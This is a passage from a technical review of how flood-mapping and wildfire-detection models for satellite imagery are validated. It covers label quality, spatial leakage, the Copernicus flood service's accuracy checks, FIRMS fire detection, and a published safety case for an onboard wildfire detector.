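where G is the green reflectance and S the shortwave-infrared reflectance. It is high over water and low over most soil and vegetation.

A single score for all water does not separate floodwater from permanent water such as lakes. In a district with 80 square kilometres of permanent water and 20 of floodwater, a model that finds all the permanent water but only half of the flood, with no false alarms, has an IoU of 90 / 100 = 0.90 for all water and 10 / 20 = 0.50 for floodwater. Responders need the floodwater figure because permanent water does not require an emergency response.

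The Copernicus flood service isolates the flood by subtracting a map of normal water. *Near Real-Time Flood Mapping from Sentinel Data Using Machine Learning Techniques* (Gerčer, Grabrijan and colleagues) instead maps water before and after the flood and subtracts one map from the other. Other researchers train a network with flood and permanent water as separate classes. When a method subtracts normal water, errors in the map of normal water carry over into the flood map. A lake missing from that map appears as a flood, and a dry field wrongly marked as seasonal water can hide a real one.

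### How researchers make reference masks

Researchers have tested many flood models on *Sen1Floods11*, a public dataset that Bonafilia, Tellman and colleagues built from 11 floods. It has 4,831 image tiles, each 512 pixels square at ten metres per pixel. For 446 of these tiles, analysts hand-corrected an automatic water map based on optical Sentinel-2 images, adding missing water, removing false water and marking unclear areas as "no data". Developers usually leave the no-data pixels out of the score, so it doesn't measure how well a model performs where trained analysts could not decide whether there was water.

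Expert labels can differ a great deal. Five radar specialists labelled the 43 floods in Kuro Siwo from radar images, starting with the Copernicus emergency map and correcting it where one existed. For a 2020 flood in French farmland, the Copernicus map and the corrected one had an IoU of only 0.48 for floodwater. Bountos and colleagues chose this flood to illustrate the problem, so it is probably worse than average. They attribute the errors in Copernicus maps to delivery times of a few hours, differences between mapping teams and changing quality standards. The Kuro Siwo labels also leave out water that radar can't detect, such as water under dense trees.

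Labeling tiles with automatic thresholds takes much less work than labeling them by hand. Bonafilia and colleagues labeled thousands of tiles this way, once from radar and once from optical images. But a network trained on such labels can learn the threshold's mistakes, and a test against labels from the same threshold would count those mistakes as correct.

Labels from a different satellite reduce this problem, because optical and radar sensors tend to fail in different ways. But the two satellites pass at different times. In Sen1Floods11, the radar and optical images were taken on the same day for five floods, within one day for four and within two days for two. If a flood shrinks by a fifth between the radar and optical passes, a perfect radar map has an IoU of 0.80 against the optical mask. Optical labels also require a fairly clear sky, so Bonafilia and colleagues dropped tiles that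 were mostly cloud. Their hand-labelled set contains no urban floods, which are among the hardest for Sentinel-1 to map.

The choice of tiles also affects the score. Gerčer and colleagues cut data from 38 floods into 5,942 tiles and kept only the 1,466 that were at least 2% flooded. Floodwater fills about 9% of the pixels in these tiles, which helps training. Testing on tiles chosen this way would overstate precision, because floodwater is much rarer in the land a flood service scans.

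### One unseen flood in Bolivia

Bonafilia and colleagues randomly split the hand-labelled tiles from ten floods into training, validation and test sets, and kept all the hand labels from the Bolivian flood for a separate test. They trained the same type of convolutional network on four kinds of labels and compared the results with Otsu's threshold. The table gives the mean IoU for floodwater.

| Method | Ten familiar floods | Bolivia |
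|---|---|---|
| Network, automatic radar labels | 0.242 | 0.330 |
| Network, automatic optical labels | 0.339 | 0.274 |
| Network, hand labels | 0.242 | 0.291 |
| Network, permanent water only | 0.169 | 0.268 |
| Otsu's threshold | 0.285 | 0.324 |

Four of the five methods did better on the new flood. Otsu's threshold is not trained on other floods, so the rise in its score from 0.285 to 0.324 suggests that the Bolivian images were easier for it. A network's score on Bolivia therefore reflects both an unfamiliar flood and easier images.

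The network with the best Bolivian score was trained on data that included automatic radar labels from that flood, on the grounds that responders could produce such labels in a real emergency. This approach is reasonable, but it does not test a model on an unseen flood. The simple threshold had a higher mean IoU than all three networks trained without those labels.

The ranking of the two methods depends on the measure. On Bolivia, the network trained on optical labels missed 22% of flooded pixels, compared with 38% for the threshold, and had a slightly lower false alarm rate. Mean IoU may rank the methods differently because it gives every tile equal weight, so a tile with one narrow stream counts as much as a tile with a wide flood.

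*U-Prithvi* (Kostejn, Essus and colleagues, 2025) used the same dataset to test whether a foundation model transfers better than a U-Net. It also tested a hybrid, called U-Prithvi, that combines a U-Net with Prithvi, a foundation model from NASA and IBM. The IoU values are much higher than those of Bonafilia and colleagues and not comparable with them, because the models use optical images rather than radar, the "flood" class includes permanent water, and the hand labels began as maps made from the same optical images.

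| Model | Familiar floods | Bolivia |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, from an earlier study | 84.0% | 70.6% |
| Prithvi, from an earlier study | 82.0% | 76.6% |
| Prithvi, new version | 76.4% | 72.4% |
| U-Prithvi | 82.2% | 79.7% |
| Larger U-Net | 80.7% | 79.9% |

The earlier study seemed to show that the foundation model is slightly less accurate than the U-Net on familiar floods but much more accurate on a new one. But when Kostejn and colleagues enlarged the U-Net from 29 to 37 million parameters, it matched their hybrid on Bolivia without any pretraining on satellite images. They add that this might not happen on another dataset.

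When Kostejn and colleagues doubled the training time from the shortest run, U-Prithvi's IoU on Bolivia rose from 71.7% to 79.7%, while its IoU on familiar floods rose only from 80.9% to 82.2%. The eight-point change on Bolivia is larger than the gap between the U-Net and Prithvi in the earlier study. Kostejn and colleagues also report how several design settings scored on Bolivia, and choosing a setting from those results would mean tuning on the test flood.

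### Ten unseen floods in Kuro Siwo

Kuro Siwo offers a much broader test, with 43 floods from 2015 to 2022 across six continents. Bountos and colleagues kept ten whole floods for testing, covering all six continents. Each example gives a model one radar image from after the flood and two from before it, which show where water normally lies.

They tested 16 models. The best was a U-Net, with an F1 score of 0.80 for floodwater (equivalent to an IoU of 0.67), 0.78 for permanent water and 0.84 for the two combined. Architecture mattered little, since 12 of the 16 models scored between 0.78 and 0.80 for floodwater, including a large transformer pretrained on more than half a million unlabelled sequences of radar images. Elevation data made almost no difference, but adding a second image from before the flood improved the results of most of the segmentation models.

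The best model's flood accuracy was fairly stable across the ten floods. Its accuracy on permanent water dropped sharply in Honduras and Australia, where rivers and lakes had overflowed and the model could not locate the boundary between normal water and flood.

This is stronger evidence than the Bolivian test that flood mapping carries over to new places. It doesn't show how much accuracy the models lose there, because Bountos and colleagues give no matching score for familiar floods. About half the floods in the full dataset are European, so the results are less informative about an average flood elsewhere. The published table gives only the best input setting for each model, so the scores are somewhat too high if those settings were chosen using the test floods.

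### How tiles leak from training into testing

A single radar scene can provide hundreds of tiles. They share a satellite pass, viewing angle, wind and soil moisture, and usually an annotator. Neighbouring tiles often show parts of the same river. If a developer splits the tiles at random, near-copies end up in both the training and the test set. This problem, called spatial leakage, lets a model score well on the test by memorising the scene.

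It is almost unavoidable with a random split. Suppose a developer cuts a scene into a grid and assigns 80% of the tiles to training. The chance that a test tile inside the grid has at least one of its four direct neighbours in the training set is

1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8%.

Bountos and colleagues name four flood datasets that mix tiles from all their floods in this way: UNOSAT, Ombria, GF-FloodNet and S1GFloods. Three of the teams that built them also ran tests on a few new floods but did not publish those images.

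Splitting by scene keeps all tiles from one satellite pass in the same set. *Explainable Flood Segmentation on Sentinel-1 SAR Imagery* (Banerjee and Daou, 2026) splits ETCI, a dataset from a NASA flood-detection challenge, this way, with 19 of its 33 scenes for training, seven for validation and seven for testing. The paper tests whether SegFormer-b2, a transformer, is better than a U-Net at separating floodwater from permanent water without an image from before the flood.

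SegFormer-b2 scored higher on all seven test scenes, by an average of 0.125 IoU (95% confidence interval 0.067 to 0.181). A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results by the direction and relative size of their differences, gave p = 0.016, the lowest two-sided p-value possible with seven pairs (2 / 2⁷).

The transformer's advantage almost vanished when Banerjee and Daou trained both models further on hand-labelled tiles from Sen1Floods11. On 27 test tiles, the average difference was 0.026 (p = 0.34) and the median difference was about zero. Each model did better than the other on 13 tiles. The transformer's remaining lead came mainly from India and Paraguay, where the floodwater was broken into many small patches.

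Banerjee and Daou conclude that further training on the target data narrows the gap between the designs. That is plausible, but 27 tiles are too few to rule out a modest difference. The tiles cover only six floods, with ten tiles from India, so they are less independent than the test requires. They also come from the dataset's original random split, so the models had already trained on other tiles from the same floods. The experiment therefore does not show which design would do better on a new flood.

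Even the ETCI result may overstate how well a model would map a new flood. The test scenes are new, but they show Bangladesh, Nebraska and northern Alabama, which probably also appear in the training scenes on other dates. Of the 7,948 test tiles, Banerjee and Daou scored only the 940 with at least 600 flooded pixels. SegFormer-b2 had a precision of 0.36 on those tiles, and counting false alarms on the other 7,008 would almost certainly lower it.

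### Does a fair test need distance?

Ecologists and soil scientists have argued over a general version of this problem. Nearby places tend to be alike, which is called spatial autocorrelation. Ordinary cross-validation randomly divides labelled points into groups, or folds, and tests on each fold in turn. Spatial cross-validation builds the folds from separate blocks of land, so test points lie some distance from training points.

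*Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts and colleagues, 2017) argues that cross-validation should use blocks, because random folds underestimate the error when a model has to predict for new places. *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton and colleagues, 2020) gives an example, a model of forest biomass trained on an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. Random cross-validation suggested that the model explained more than half of the variation in biomass, but it explained almost none when test areas were kept away from training areas.

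Wadoux and colleagues replied in 2021 with *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. The accuracy of a map of a fixed region is its average correctness over all the pixels in that region. Checking a random sample of those pixels against the truth gives an unbiased estimate of that average, even when neighbouring pixels are alike. In their biomass experiment, spatial cross-validation underestimated the map's accuracy and was more biased than ordinary cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation also gave wrong estimates when the sample was strongly clustered, but the error was smaller.

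The two sides are largely estimating different things. Wadoux and colleagues want to measure how accurate one map is across the region it covers, while a developer who plans to use a flood model next year wants to know how well it will work somewhere none of the labels came from. No random sample of old flood images can represent that new place, so holding out whole floods is the better test for this purpose.

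Testing on a held-out flood can still give a score that is too low. Roberts and colleagues themselves warned that holding out blocks of data may force a model to extrapolate. If a dataset has only one flood among rice paddies, holding it out tests a model trained without images of flooded paddies, whereas the deployed model will have been trained on that flood. The next flood could equally contain something that no training image shows, and the held-out score would then be too high.

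### Measuring how unfamiliar a place is

Meyer and Pebesma proposed in 2021, in *Predicting into unknown space?*, that developers should mark where a model's test score can reasonably apply. Their "area of applicability" depends on how far a new point lies from the training data, measured in the model's inputs and not in kilometres. The method has four steps:

1. Put every input, such as radar brightness or slope, on a common scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
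2. Multiply each input *j* by a weight w_j that reflects its importance to the model. The distance between two points *a* and *b* is then d(a, b) = √( Σ_j [w_j (a_j − b_j)]² ).
3. Find the distance from the new point *k* to its nearest training point and divide it by d̄, the average distance between training points. This gives the dissimilarity index, DI_k = min_i d(k, i) / d̄.
4. Calculate the same index for each training point, using its nearest neighbour from a different cross-validation fold. The largest value, leaving out outliers, becomes the threshold. New points above it lie outside the area of applicability.

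For example, suppose a pixel differs from its nearest training point by 0.6 in scaled brightness (weight 0.8) and by 1.5 in scaled slope (weight 0.2). The distance is √(0.48² + 0.30²) = 0.57. If d̄ is 1.2, the index is 0.47. If the threshold is 0.35, the pixel lies outside the area, and the test score does not indicate how accurate the model is there.

Cross-validation with spatial blocks usually gives a higher error estimate than cross-validation with random folds, but the estimate applies to a larger area.

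The method does not detect every kind of unfamiliar flood. Flooded land and dry sand can have the same radar brightness and slope, and the index would treat them as identical. The method also suits models with a short list of inputs better than networks that process whole images. For such networks, a developer would have to choose which internal features to measure, and the result would depend on that choice.

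### How the Copernicus flood service checks its maps

The Global Flood Monitoring service has processed new Sentinel-1 land images automatically since 2021. It typically delivers a map within five hours of the image, according to *The fully-automatic Sentinel-1 Global Flood Monitoring service* (Wagner, Bauer-Marschallinger and colleagues, 2025). The service uses three algorithms based on statistics and fuzzy rules rather than one trained network. One compares the image with an earlier one from the same orbit, a second combines radar brightness with terrain data, and the third checks each pixel against its own history. When all three return a result for a pixel, the service marks it as flooded only if at least two classify it as flooded.

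The service's contract sets an accuracy target of 70% on the Critical Success Index (CSI), which has the same formula as IoU. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published the results for 2025 in July 2026. Ten of the 12 selected floods met the target, with a CSI between 72.7% and 89.1%. Coastal Ecuador (63.4%) and central Ireland (67.0%) missed it. If the 12 were a random draw from all floods, the share that meets the target could be anywhere from about 52% to 98%. Changes to the processing seem to have improved accuracy. In the assessment for 2024, Seewald and Pasik report that a new final processing step, which the service adopted in April 2025, raised CSI by an average of 6.3%.

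The mask of normal water is weaker than the flood layer. Nine of the 12 sites met the target, but northern Togo, northern Thailand and eastern India scored only 31.3%, 38.9% and 53.1%. These scores exclude seasonal water. The Joint Research Centre does not present results for it because they are generally very low, with major discrepancies between the service's mask and the reference data. Yet the service subtracts from every flood map a monthly mask that includes seasonal water. In an outside check, *Evaluating Copernicus Global Flood Monitoring (GFM) Service trade-offs*, Garg, He and colleagues (2026) compared the service with detailed same-day maps of 20 floods. They trace many of the errors to the mask of normal water and find that accuracy falls for small, local floods. Wagner and colleagues also report lower accuracy for smaller floods and in arid regions, and warn that gaps in satellite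 coverage may leave a significant percentage of floods undetected.

Overall accuracy makes the maps look much better. GeoVille's *Global Flood Monitoring Report 2022* reports 95.51%, plus or minus 0.18 percentage points, for the service's archive, based on about 55,000 sample points around the world. The margin is narrow because there are so many points, but dry land dominates the score, just as intact buildings do in damage mapping. Overall accuracy can therefore hide large differences in how well floods are mapped. In early tests that Hostache presented at a workshop, the service's combined map had an overall accuracy of 95% in Myanmar and 94% in Greece, but its CSI was 0.91 in Myanmar and only 0.70 in Greece.

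Any such score depends on how the test treats the service's exclusion mask, which covers many cities and other places where Sentinel-1 cannot reliably detect floods. Suppose a flood covers 100 square kilometres, 30 of them under the mask. Outside the mask, the service finds 60 of the 70 flooded square kilometres and wrongly adds 5. Its CSI is 60 / 75 = 0.80 if the test ignores the masked area, but 60 / 105 = 0.57 if the masked flood counts as missed. A mayor whose town lies under the mask needs the lower figure, because the higher one only describes the method where it is meant to work.

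Users can also misread the masked areas. According to the Expert Flood Monitoring Alliance's *Global Flood Monitoring (GFM) Product User Manual* (2025), when the algorithms find a flood on a pixel that the exclusion mask covers, the service changes the value to 0, the code for "no flood". Someone who opens the flood layer without the mask therefore can't distinguish ground the service classified as dry from ground it could not assess. Elsewhere, though, the manual describes excluded pixels as "no-data".

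## How are wildfire detectors validated, and what did a full safety case find?

Researchers usually validate a wildfire detector by comparing its output with sharper satellite images of the same fires. A safety case published in 2023 argued that a fire-detecting neural network was safe enough to run on small satellites. The network raised no false alarms in its internal test, but it failed on every city image that a separate team collected. The labels for the internal test came from a threshold rule that is itself prone to misclassifying hot roofs and factories as fires.

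### How FIRMS detects heat

NASA's Fire Information for Resource Management System (FIRMS) publishes fire detections from around the world, typically within three hours of a satellite pass. According to NASA's *FIRMS FAQ*, the data come from the MODIS sensors on two older satellites and the VIIRS sensors on three newer ones. MODIS pixels are about a kilometre across, and VIIRS pixels can be as small as 375 metres.

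Giglio, Schroeder and Justice, in *The collection 6 MODIS active fire detection algorithm and fire products* (2016), describe the rules for MODIS. The algorithm uses brightness temperature, which expresses the radiation from a pixel as the temperature of an ideal surface that would emit the same amount. T₄ and T₁₁ are the brightness temperatures at 4 and 11 micrometres, and ΔT is T₄ − T₁₁. In daytime the algorithm works roughly as follows:

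1. It sets aside cloudy pixels and pixels with missing data.
2. It picks out potential fires, which are pixels where T₄ and ΔT are both at least 5 kelvin above the average for a wide surrounding region, within fixed limits, and where near-infrared reflectance is below 0.35.
3. It compares each potential fire with its neighbours in a window of up to 21 by 21 pixels. ΔT must exceed the neighbours' mean by 6 kelvin and by 3.5 times their spread, and T₄ must exceed their mean by three times their spread. One further check looks at T₁₁ or at other fires nearby. A pixel above 360 kelvin skips these comparisons.
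4. It rejects detections that look like sun glint, the edge of a desert, a coastline or a small forest clearing.

Suppose the neighbours have a mean T₄ of 305 kelvin with a spread of 2, and a mean ΔT of 8 with a spread of 1.5. A pixel then passes both comparisons if its T₄ is above 311 and its ΔT is above 14. A pixel with a T₄ of 318 and a ΔT of 19 would pass, although its average temperature of 318 kelvin (45 °C) is far below that of a flame. Comparing pixels with their neighbours therefore lets a sensor with kilometre-wide pixels detect a fire that fills only a small part of one.

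Each MODIS fire detection has a confidence value from 0 to 100%. Giglio and colleagues calculate it as the geometric mean of up to five scores, based on things like how far the pixel stands out from its neighbours and how many of them are cloudy. The value is not the probability that the fire is real. NASA advises caution in using it because it probably means different things in different parts of the world.

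### What FIRMS misses

Giglio and colleagues measured errors by comparing MODIS with 2,466 scenes from 2001 to 2006 taken by ASTER, a sharper instrument on one of the two satellites that carry MODIS. Each ASTER pixel is 30 metres wide. Both instruments capture the same ground at the same moment, so a fire can't start, move or go out between the two images.

MODIS missed 86.2% of the fires that ASTER detected. Most of the missed fires were small, since ASTER can detect about four square metres of flame. The miss rate fell below 10% where a MODIS pixel contained at least 140 ASTER fire pixels, and it levelled off at about 5% above roughly 250 pixels, or about 22 hectares. The share of fires that MODIS detected ranged from 7% in the Middle East to 26% in Australia and New Zealand, mainly because typical fire sizes differ.

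False alarms were much rarer, at 1.2% of daytime detections worldwide, compared with 2.4% for the previous version of the algorithm. An earlier study found a rate of about 35% linked to small forest clearings in the Brazilian Amazon. Giglio and colleagues added the clearing test because of those false alarms and set its thresholds using 65 scenes reserved for training. They found no false alarms among 838 night-time detections, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4%.

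The 1.2% does not include steel mills and other industrial heat sources, because users can filter these out by their persistence. The miss rate does not include fires hidden from both instruments by thick cloud or dense tree canopy, or fires that burn out between satellite passes.

### The Schroeder conditions

Landsat-8's 30-metre pixels let it map much smaller fires than MODIS can. *Active fire detection using Landsat-8/OLI data* (Schroeder, Oliva and colleagues, 2016) sets out rules for detecting fires in Landsat-8 images, which many later studies call the Schroeder conditions. The rules rely on shortwave-infrared light near 2.2 micrometres (band 7), where flames add their own radiation to reflected sunlight. Near-infrared light (band 5) responds little to fire but usually rises and falls with band 7 over ground that is not burning, so a large gap between the two suggests fire.

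With ρ for reflectance, a daytime pixel counts as an unambiguous fire if

ρ₇ / ρ₅ > 2.5 and ρ₇ − ρ₅ > 0.3 and ρ₇ > 0.5.

A second rule catches fires so intense that they overload band 7 and produce a falsely low reading. Weaker candidates need only a ratio above 1.8 and a difference above 0.17, but their ratio must also exceed the mean of the surrounding 61 by 61 pixels by 0.8 or three standard deviations, whichever is larger. Band 7 must pass a similar test.

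Suppose a burning pixel has ρ₇ = 0.62 and ρ₅ = 0.20. The ratio is 3.1 and the difference is 0.42, so the rule marks it as fire. A hot, reflective factory roof with ρ₇ = 0.55 and ρ₅ = 0.21 has a ratio of 2.6 and a difference of 0.34, so the rule marks it as fire too.

Schroeder and colleagues added a check against earlier images to address this problem. Vegetation in a 30-metre square burns out within days, so if the rules flagged the same square in the previous 176 days, the source is probably a gas flare or a factory. If the square was bright in band 7 on average over that period, it is probably a roof or bare soil.

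The check prevents many false alarms in cities. In one urban scene from eastern China, the rules flagged 179 pixels, and the check removed 153 of them. Nine of the remaining 26 were also on factories and other urban structures rather than vegetation fires, a false alarm rate of 34.6%. Without the check, the rate would have been about 91%.

Schroeder and colleagues report an overall false alarm rate of 0.2% for 13 daytime scenes. That figure pools all the pixels, and nearly three quarters of them come from three scenes with very many fires, in South Africa, northern India and Australia. The unweighted average of the 13 scenes' rates is 4.5%.

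The team also tested the rules on two fires of known size and position, which is rare in this field. The rules detected both fires, a burning plot of 11 by 13 metres in Germany and one of 3 by 10 metres in Brazil.

### What a network learns from rule-made labels

As in flood mapping, researchers often use threshold rules to label images because drawing masks by hand takes so long. In *Active Fire Detection in Landsat-8 Imagery*, Pereira, Fusioka and colleagues (2021) published more than 150,000 image patches from around the world, most of them with masks from three sets of rules, including the Schroeder conditions. A smaller part of the collection has hand-drawn masks. *Fighting Fires from Space* (2025) uses the same collection to train newer networks and cites the volume of data as the reason for preferring automatic labels.

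As with flood maps, a test can't reveal a rule's mistakes if the same rule made both the training and test labels. The Schroeder conditions have a precision of 88%, a recall of 70% and an IoU of 0.64 against the hand-drawn masks. A network that copied the conditions exactly would therefore have an IoU of 1.00 on test labels made by the conditions and 0.64 on the hand-drawn masks.

A network can do better than the rule used to train it. A three-band U-Net trained only on masks from the Schroeder conditions found about 80% of the hand-marked fire pixels, compared with 70% for the conditions themselves, and had slightly higher precision. The best combination that Pereira and colleagues tried used all three sets of rules and had a precision of 87.2% and a recall of 92.4%. Because a rule has hard cut-offs, it misses some fire pixels that closely resemble others it catches, and a network can classify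 such similar pixels more consistently.

A network trained on a rule's output can't be expected to correct errors that the rule makes consistently. For example, all three sets of rules reported fires in an image of Milan, and so did a network trained on their output. If the training labels mark hot roofs as fire, the network has no basis for learning to tell them apart. The check against earlier images would remove many of these errors, but a network that processes one image at a time can't perform it.

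*Land8Fire* (2025) makes a similar criticism of earlier research and offers more than 20,000 patches with masks drawn by people.

### The safety case for an onboard detector

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety case that the University of York and Craft Prospect, a space company in Glasgow, produced as part of a project called ACTIONS. Hawkins and colleagues believe it is the first fully developed safety case for a machine learning component.

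The plan was for eight small satellites, each with an onboard neural network that searches images for fire. A full image takes up 20.4 megabytes and a text alert about 5 kilobytes. During an eight-minute contact with the ground, a satellite could send about 30 images, whereas 30 alerts would take 0.12 seconds. According to Hawkins and colleagues, FIRMS can take up to 51 hours to report a fire because its satellites may not return for two days.

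They followed AMLAS, a method set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). Its six stages are scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At each stage the developers produce evidence and part of the safety argument, which breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. The developers may have to return to an earlier stage after a bad result.

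The first AMLAS stage, scoping, takes its hazards and requirements from a safety assessment of the whole system. That assessment identified two hazards: emergency services miss a fire, or they go to a fire that does not exist. Four system requirements follow from these hazards, and the second stage turned three of them into requirements for the network.

| System requirement | Requirement for the network |
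|---|---|
| Locate a fire within 200 metres of its true position | Mark nothing 6 or more pixels (180 metres) outside the real fire |
| Inform emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting | None |
| Identify 95% of active wildfires that the instrument images | Identify 95% of real fires that satisfy the Schroeder conditions |
| Raise no more false alarms than FIRMS, given as 52 a month | Report fire in a frame without one at most 52 times a month |

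Hawkins and colleagues assigned the three-hour limit to the satellites and communication links rather than the network. But they also excluded night from the network's required operating conditions. A fire that starts at dusk would then go undetected until morning, so the network also affects whether the system can meet the three-hour limit.

The safety case bases its 95% target on a 5% miss rate attributed to FIRMS, citing Giglio and colleagues. In that study, MODIS achieved a 5% miss rate only where fire covered about 22 hectares or more of a pixel. The safety case covers fires as small as 30 metres across, and MODIS misses a far larger share of fires that small. The target is therefore stricter than the FIRMS performance it was meant to match.

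However, the requirement for the network is weaker than the one for the system because it covers only fires that satisfy the Schroeder conditions, which miss about 30% of hand-marked fire pixels. The share of whole fires missed is probably smaller, since many of the missed pixels belong to fires that the conditions detect in other pixels, but the safety case includes no estimate of it.

The fourth requirement, robustness, is that the network meets the other three across five types of land, three fire sizes, two levels of intensity, five levels of cloud, three times of day and four seasons. Hawkins and colleagues wanted the data to include all 1,800 combinations (5 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 4).

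### Three datasets

Hawkins and colleagues made separate datasets for developing the network, testing it internally and verifying it. The development data came from a public collection, *A Large-Scale Dataset for Active Fire Detection/Segmentation (Landsat-8)* (2020), which covers South America in 2018. A rule based on seven bands produced the collection's labels. Hawkins and colleagues do not name the rule at this point, but their description fits the Schroeder conditions. They warn that the labels may mark intense urban heat as fire.

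Their own data requirements include correct labels for every sample with fire in it. They compared some masks with ordinary visible-light images, found a small number of errors and accepted them as a common limitation of large datasets. A visible-light image is a poor way to find this error, because it may not show whether a bright patch in a town is hot.

The internal test set consisted of a labelled subset of the South American collection used for development and unlabelled imagery of Oregon, the intended area of use. The University of York's *Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*, the project's own guidance, describes the internal test set as independent of the development data. In the journal article, however, the labelled part has the same sensor, year, continent and labelling rule as the development data. It may have been separate from the training images, but it could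 not expose an error common to both.

A team from another organisation collected the verification data and did not tell the developers which images contained fires. It looked for difficult cases as well as typical ones.

All the test images came from Landsat-8, which passes overhead in mid-morning. The safety case requires the network to work from 7 to 9 a.m., from noon to 2 p.m. and from 4 to 6 p.m., so no test image was taken during any of these periods. Low sun and hot afternoon ground change what the bands record, and the safety case contains no direct evidence about either.

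### The internal test

**Learning.** The network was a U-Net that used three Landsat bands, one blue and two shortwave infrared. The first version took 128-by-128-pixel tiles and missed significant areas of fire, so the developers switched to 48-by-48-pixel tiles.

The final network had a mean IoU of 0.93 on 1,000 labelled tiles, which is the average of its IoU for fire and its IoU for background. If the background IoU was close to 1, as it normally is when fire fills a small part of a tile, the fire IoU was about 0.86.

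Hawkins and colleagues report no false alarms and eight misses, or 0.8%. Both figures depend on their IoU thresholds. They counted a tile as a miss if its fire IoU was below 0.3, and as a false alarm if its non-fire IoU was below 0.99.

The second threshold is remarkably lenient. In a 48 by 48 tile with no fire, a network that wrongly marks *n* pixels has a non-fire IoU of

(2,304 − n) / 2,304.

This drops below 0.99 only when *n* is at least 24. The network could therefore have marked 23 pixels of empty ground (about two hectares) as burning without a false alarm appearing in the results. In their own tests, Schroeder and colleagues found that 84% of false alarms were single pixels or pairs, and the largest cluster had six pixels. The internal test would not have counted any of these, even with perfect labels.

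The York guidance defines a false alarm slightly differently, requiring both that the score be below the threshold and that the network reported fire in a tile that has none. This does not remove the problem. Unlike the article's discussion of the result, the guidance qualifies the figure of zero by warning that an algorithm made the labels, that some of them probably show fire where there was none, and that later tests revealed false alarms.

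The 0.8% miss rate is eight misses divided by all 1,000 tiles, including any without fire. If half the tiles contained fire, the miss rate among those tiles would be 1.6%. That rate would exceed the 5% limit only if fewer than 160 tiles contained fire, so the network probably met the target on these labels.

The developers compared the unlabelled Oregon images with the network's output by eye and saw no misses. The test used 1,428 tiles, the number needed to cover a single image of 2,000 by 1,600 pixels.

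### Every city image failed

For verification, the separate team chose one region for each type of land: New Zealand for temperate rainforest, North Dakota for farmland, Greater Tokyo for cities, southern New England for industry and the Canadian prairies for grassland. Within each region it looked for images with different amounts of cloud and with small fires, large fires or none.

The network failed on every urban image, producing many false detections in each. It also failed on one non-urban image, where its mask did not line up with the real fire. Hawkins and colleagues could not explain that error and were still investigating it.

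They concluded that the network is unsuitable for urban areas and that the safety case should record this as a limit on its use. The internal test had shown no false alarms, but verification with a modest number of images from a place unlike the training data revealed a serious fault. The failure matches what Schroeder and colleagues had found in China seven years earlier.

Hawkins and colleagues do not establish why the network failed in Tokyo. Wrong labels in the training data are a likely cause, but the network may also have learned too little about large cities from its South American images. The safety case includes no evidence from explanation methods, so it does not show which features of the Tokyo images set off the alarms. A later section compares the problems found with such methods and with ordinary tests.

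With one region for each type of land, the results give little information about variation within a type. Tokyo may be harder than a small town in Oregon, and farmland in North Dakota may be easier than farmland elsewhere. The verification team looked for fires under 30 metres or over 100 metres long, although the safety case excludes the smallest fires and covers those between 30 and 100 metres. The team also used FIRMS to find images with fires, so these images can't show whether the network finds fires that FIRMS misses, which would be one of the main reasons to launch it.

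The operators must also decide how to enforce a recorded limit on use. They could ignore all alerts from built-up land, much as the Copernicus flood service masks places where its method is unreliable. This would avoid false alarms there, but it would also miss real fires that reach the edge of a town, which threaten far more people than fires in remote forest.

### Simulated passes over Oregon

**Deployment.** The satellites had not been launched, so the developers ran the network on the intended hardware and fed it Landsat-8 images of Oregon as if a satellite were passing over. They planned to compare its detections with FIRMS data, but that data came from a different time of day and the fires could have changed in between. They instead judged the detections by eye, using a display in which burning pixels appear bright blue.

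Many cases were ambiguous, so the researchers counted the errors in three ways. The generous count treated small, bright, isolated detections as real fires. The moderate count treated them as false alarms if the place looked built up. The critical count was also stricter about duller detections, and if the network had left very dull pixels unmarked, it counted them as possible misses.

| Way of judging | Misses | False alarms | False alarms as a share of detections |
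|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 | 2.85% |
| Critical | 7 | 96 | 9.44% |

Hawkins and colleagues write that they divided the false alarms by all 921 detections, which would give 2.93% and 10.42%. Their published percentages instead match dividing by 921 plus the false alarms, so 921 is probably the number of correct detections.

The miss rate was below 1% under all three ways of judging, well below the 5% limit. This is the strongest result in the safety case, but it applies only to fires a person could see in the same satellite image. Smoke or cloud thick enough to make the network miss a fire would usually prevent the judge from seeing it too.

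The zero in the generous count is much weaker evidence because isolated bright detections are fires by definition in that count, so a hot roof on its own would be classed as a fire.

### Did the detector meet the limit of 52 false alarms?

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the network met the limit of 52 false alarms a month under the generous and moderate counts and "marginally missed" it under the critical one. The critical count was 96, 85% over the limit, and the comparison itself has bigger problems.

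Hawkins and colleagues estimate that FIRMS detects about 5,000 wildfires a month across the whole United States, and that on average about 52 of these detections are false. They treat the 52 as indicative for Oregon, which covers about 2.6% of the country's area. If false alarms were spread evenly, Oregon would have one or two a month. The real number may well be higher in the fire season, but it would have to be almost 40 times higher than that even share to reach 52.

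The time periods also differ, because the limit applies to a month of operation and the 27 and 96 false alarms come from simulated satellite passes. The article describes several scenarios but attributes the 921 detections to "the pass", so it is unclear how many passes the totals cover. If the totals cover one pass and the satellites flew over similar scenes ten times in a month, the moderate count of 27 would become 270 false alarms.

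Comparing percentages avoids the mismatch in area and time. The FIRMS share is 1.04% (52 out of 5,000). The network's share was nearly three times as high under the moderate count and nine times under the critical count. The comparison is still rough, because one large fire can appear as many separate detections in an image with 30-metre pixels. The 1.2% measured by Giglio and colleagues leaves out industrial heat, and any FIRMS figure that does the same will look better than a count that includes factories.

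Matching FIRMS may not be enough, although the York guidance treats equal or better performance as safe and AMLAS allows developers to use an existing system as their standard for acceptable risk. Fire services would receive the new alerts in addition to those from FIRMS, so a second service with 52 false alarms of its own could double the total. Hawkins and colleagues warn that operators may start to ignore a system that is wrong too often, or switch it off. They expect responders to check alerts against other sources, which would reduce the harm.

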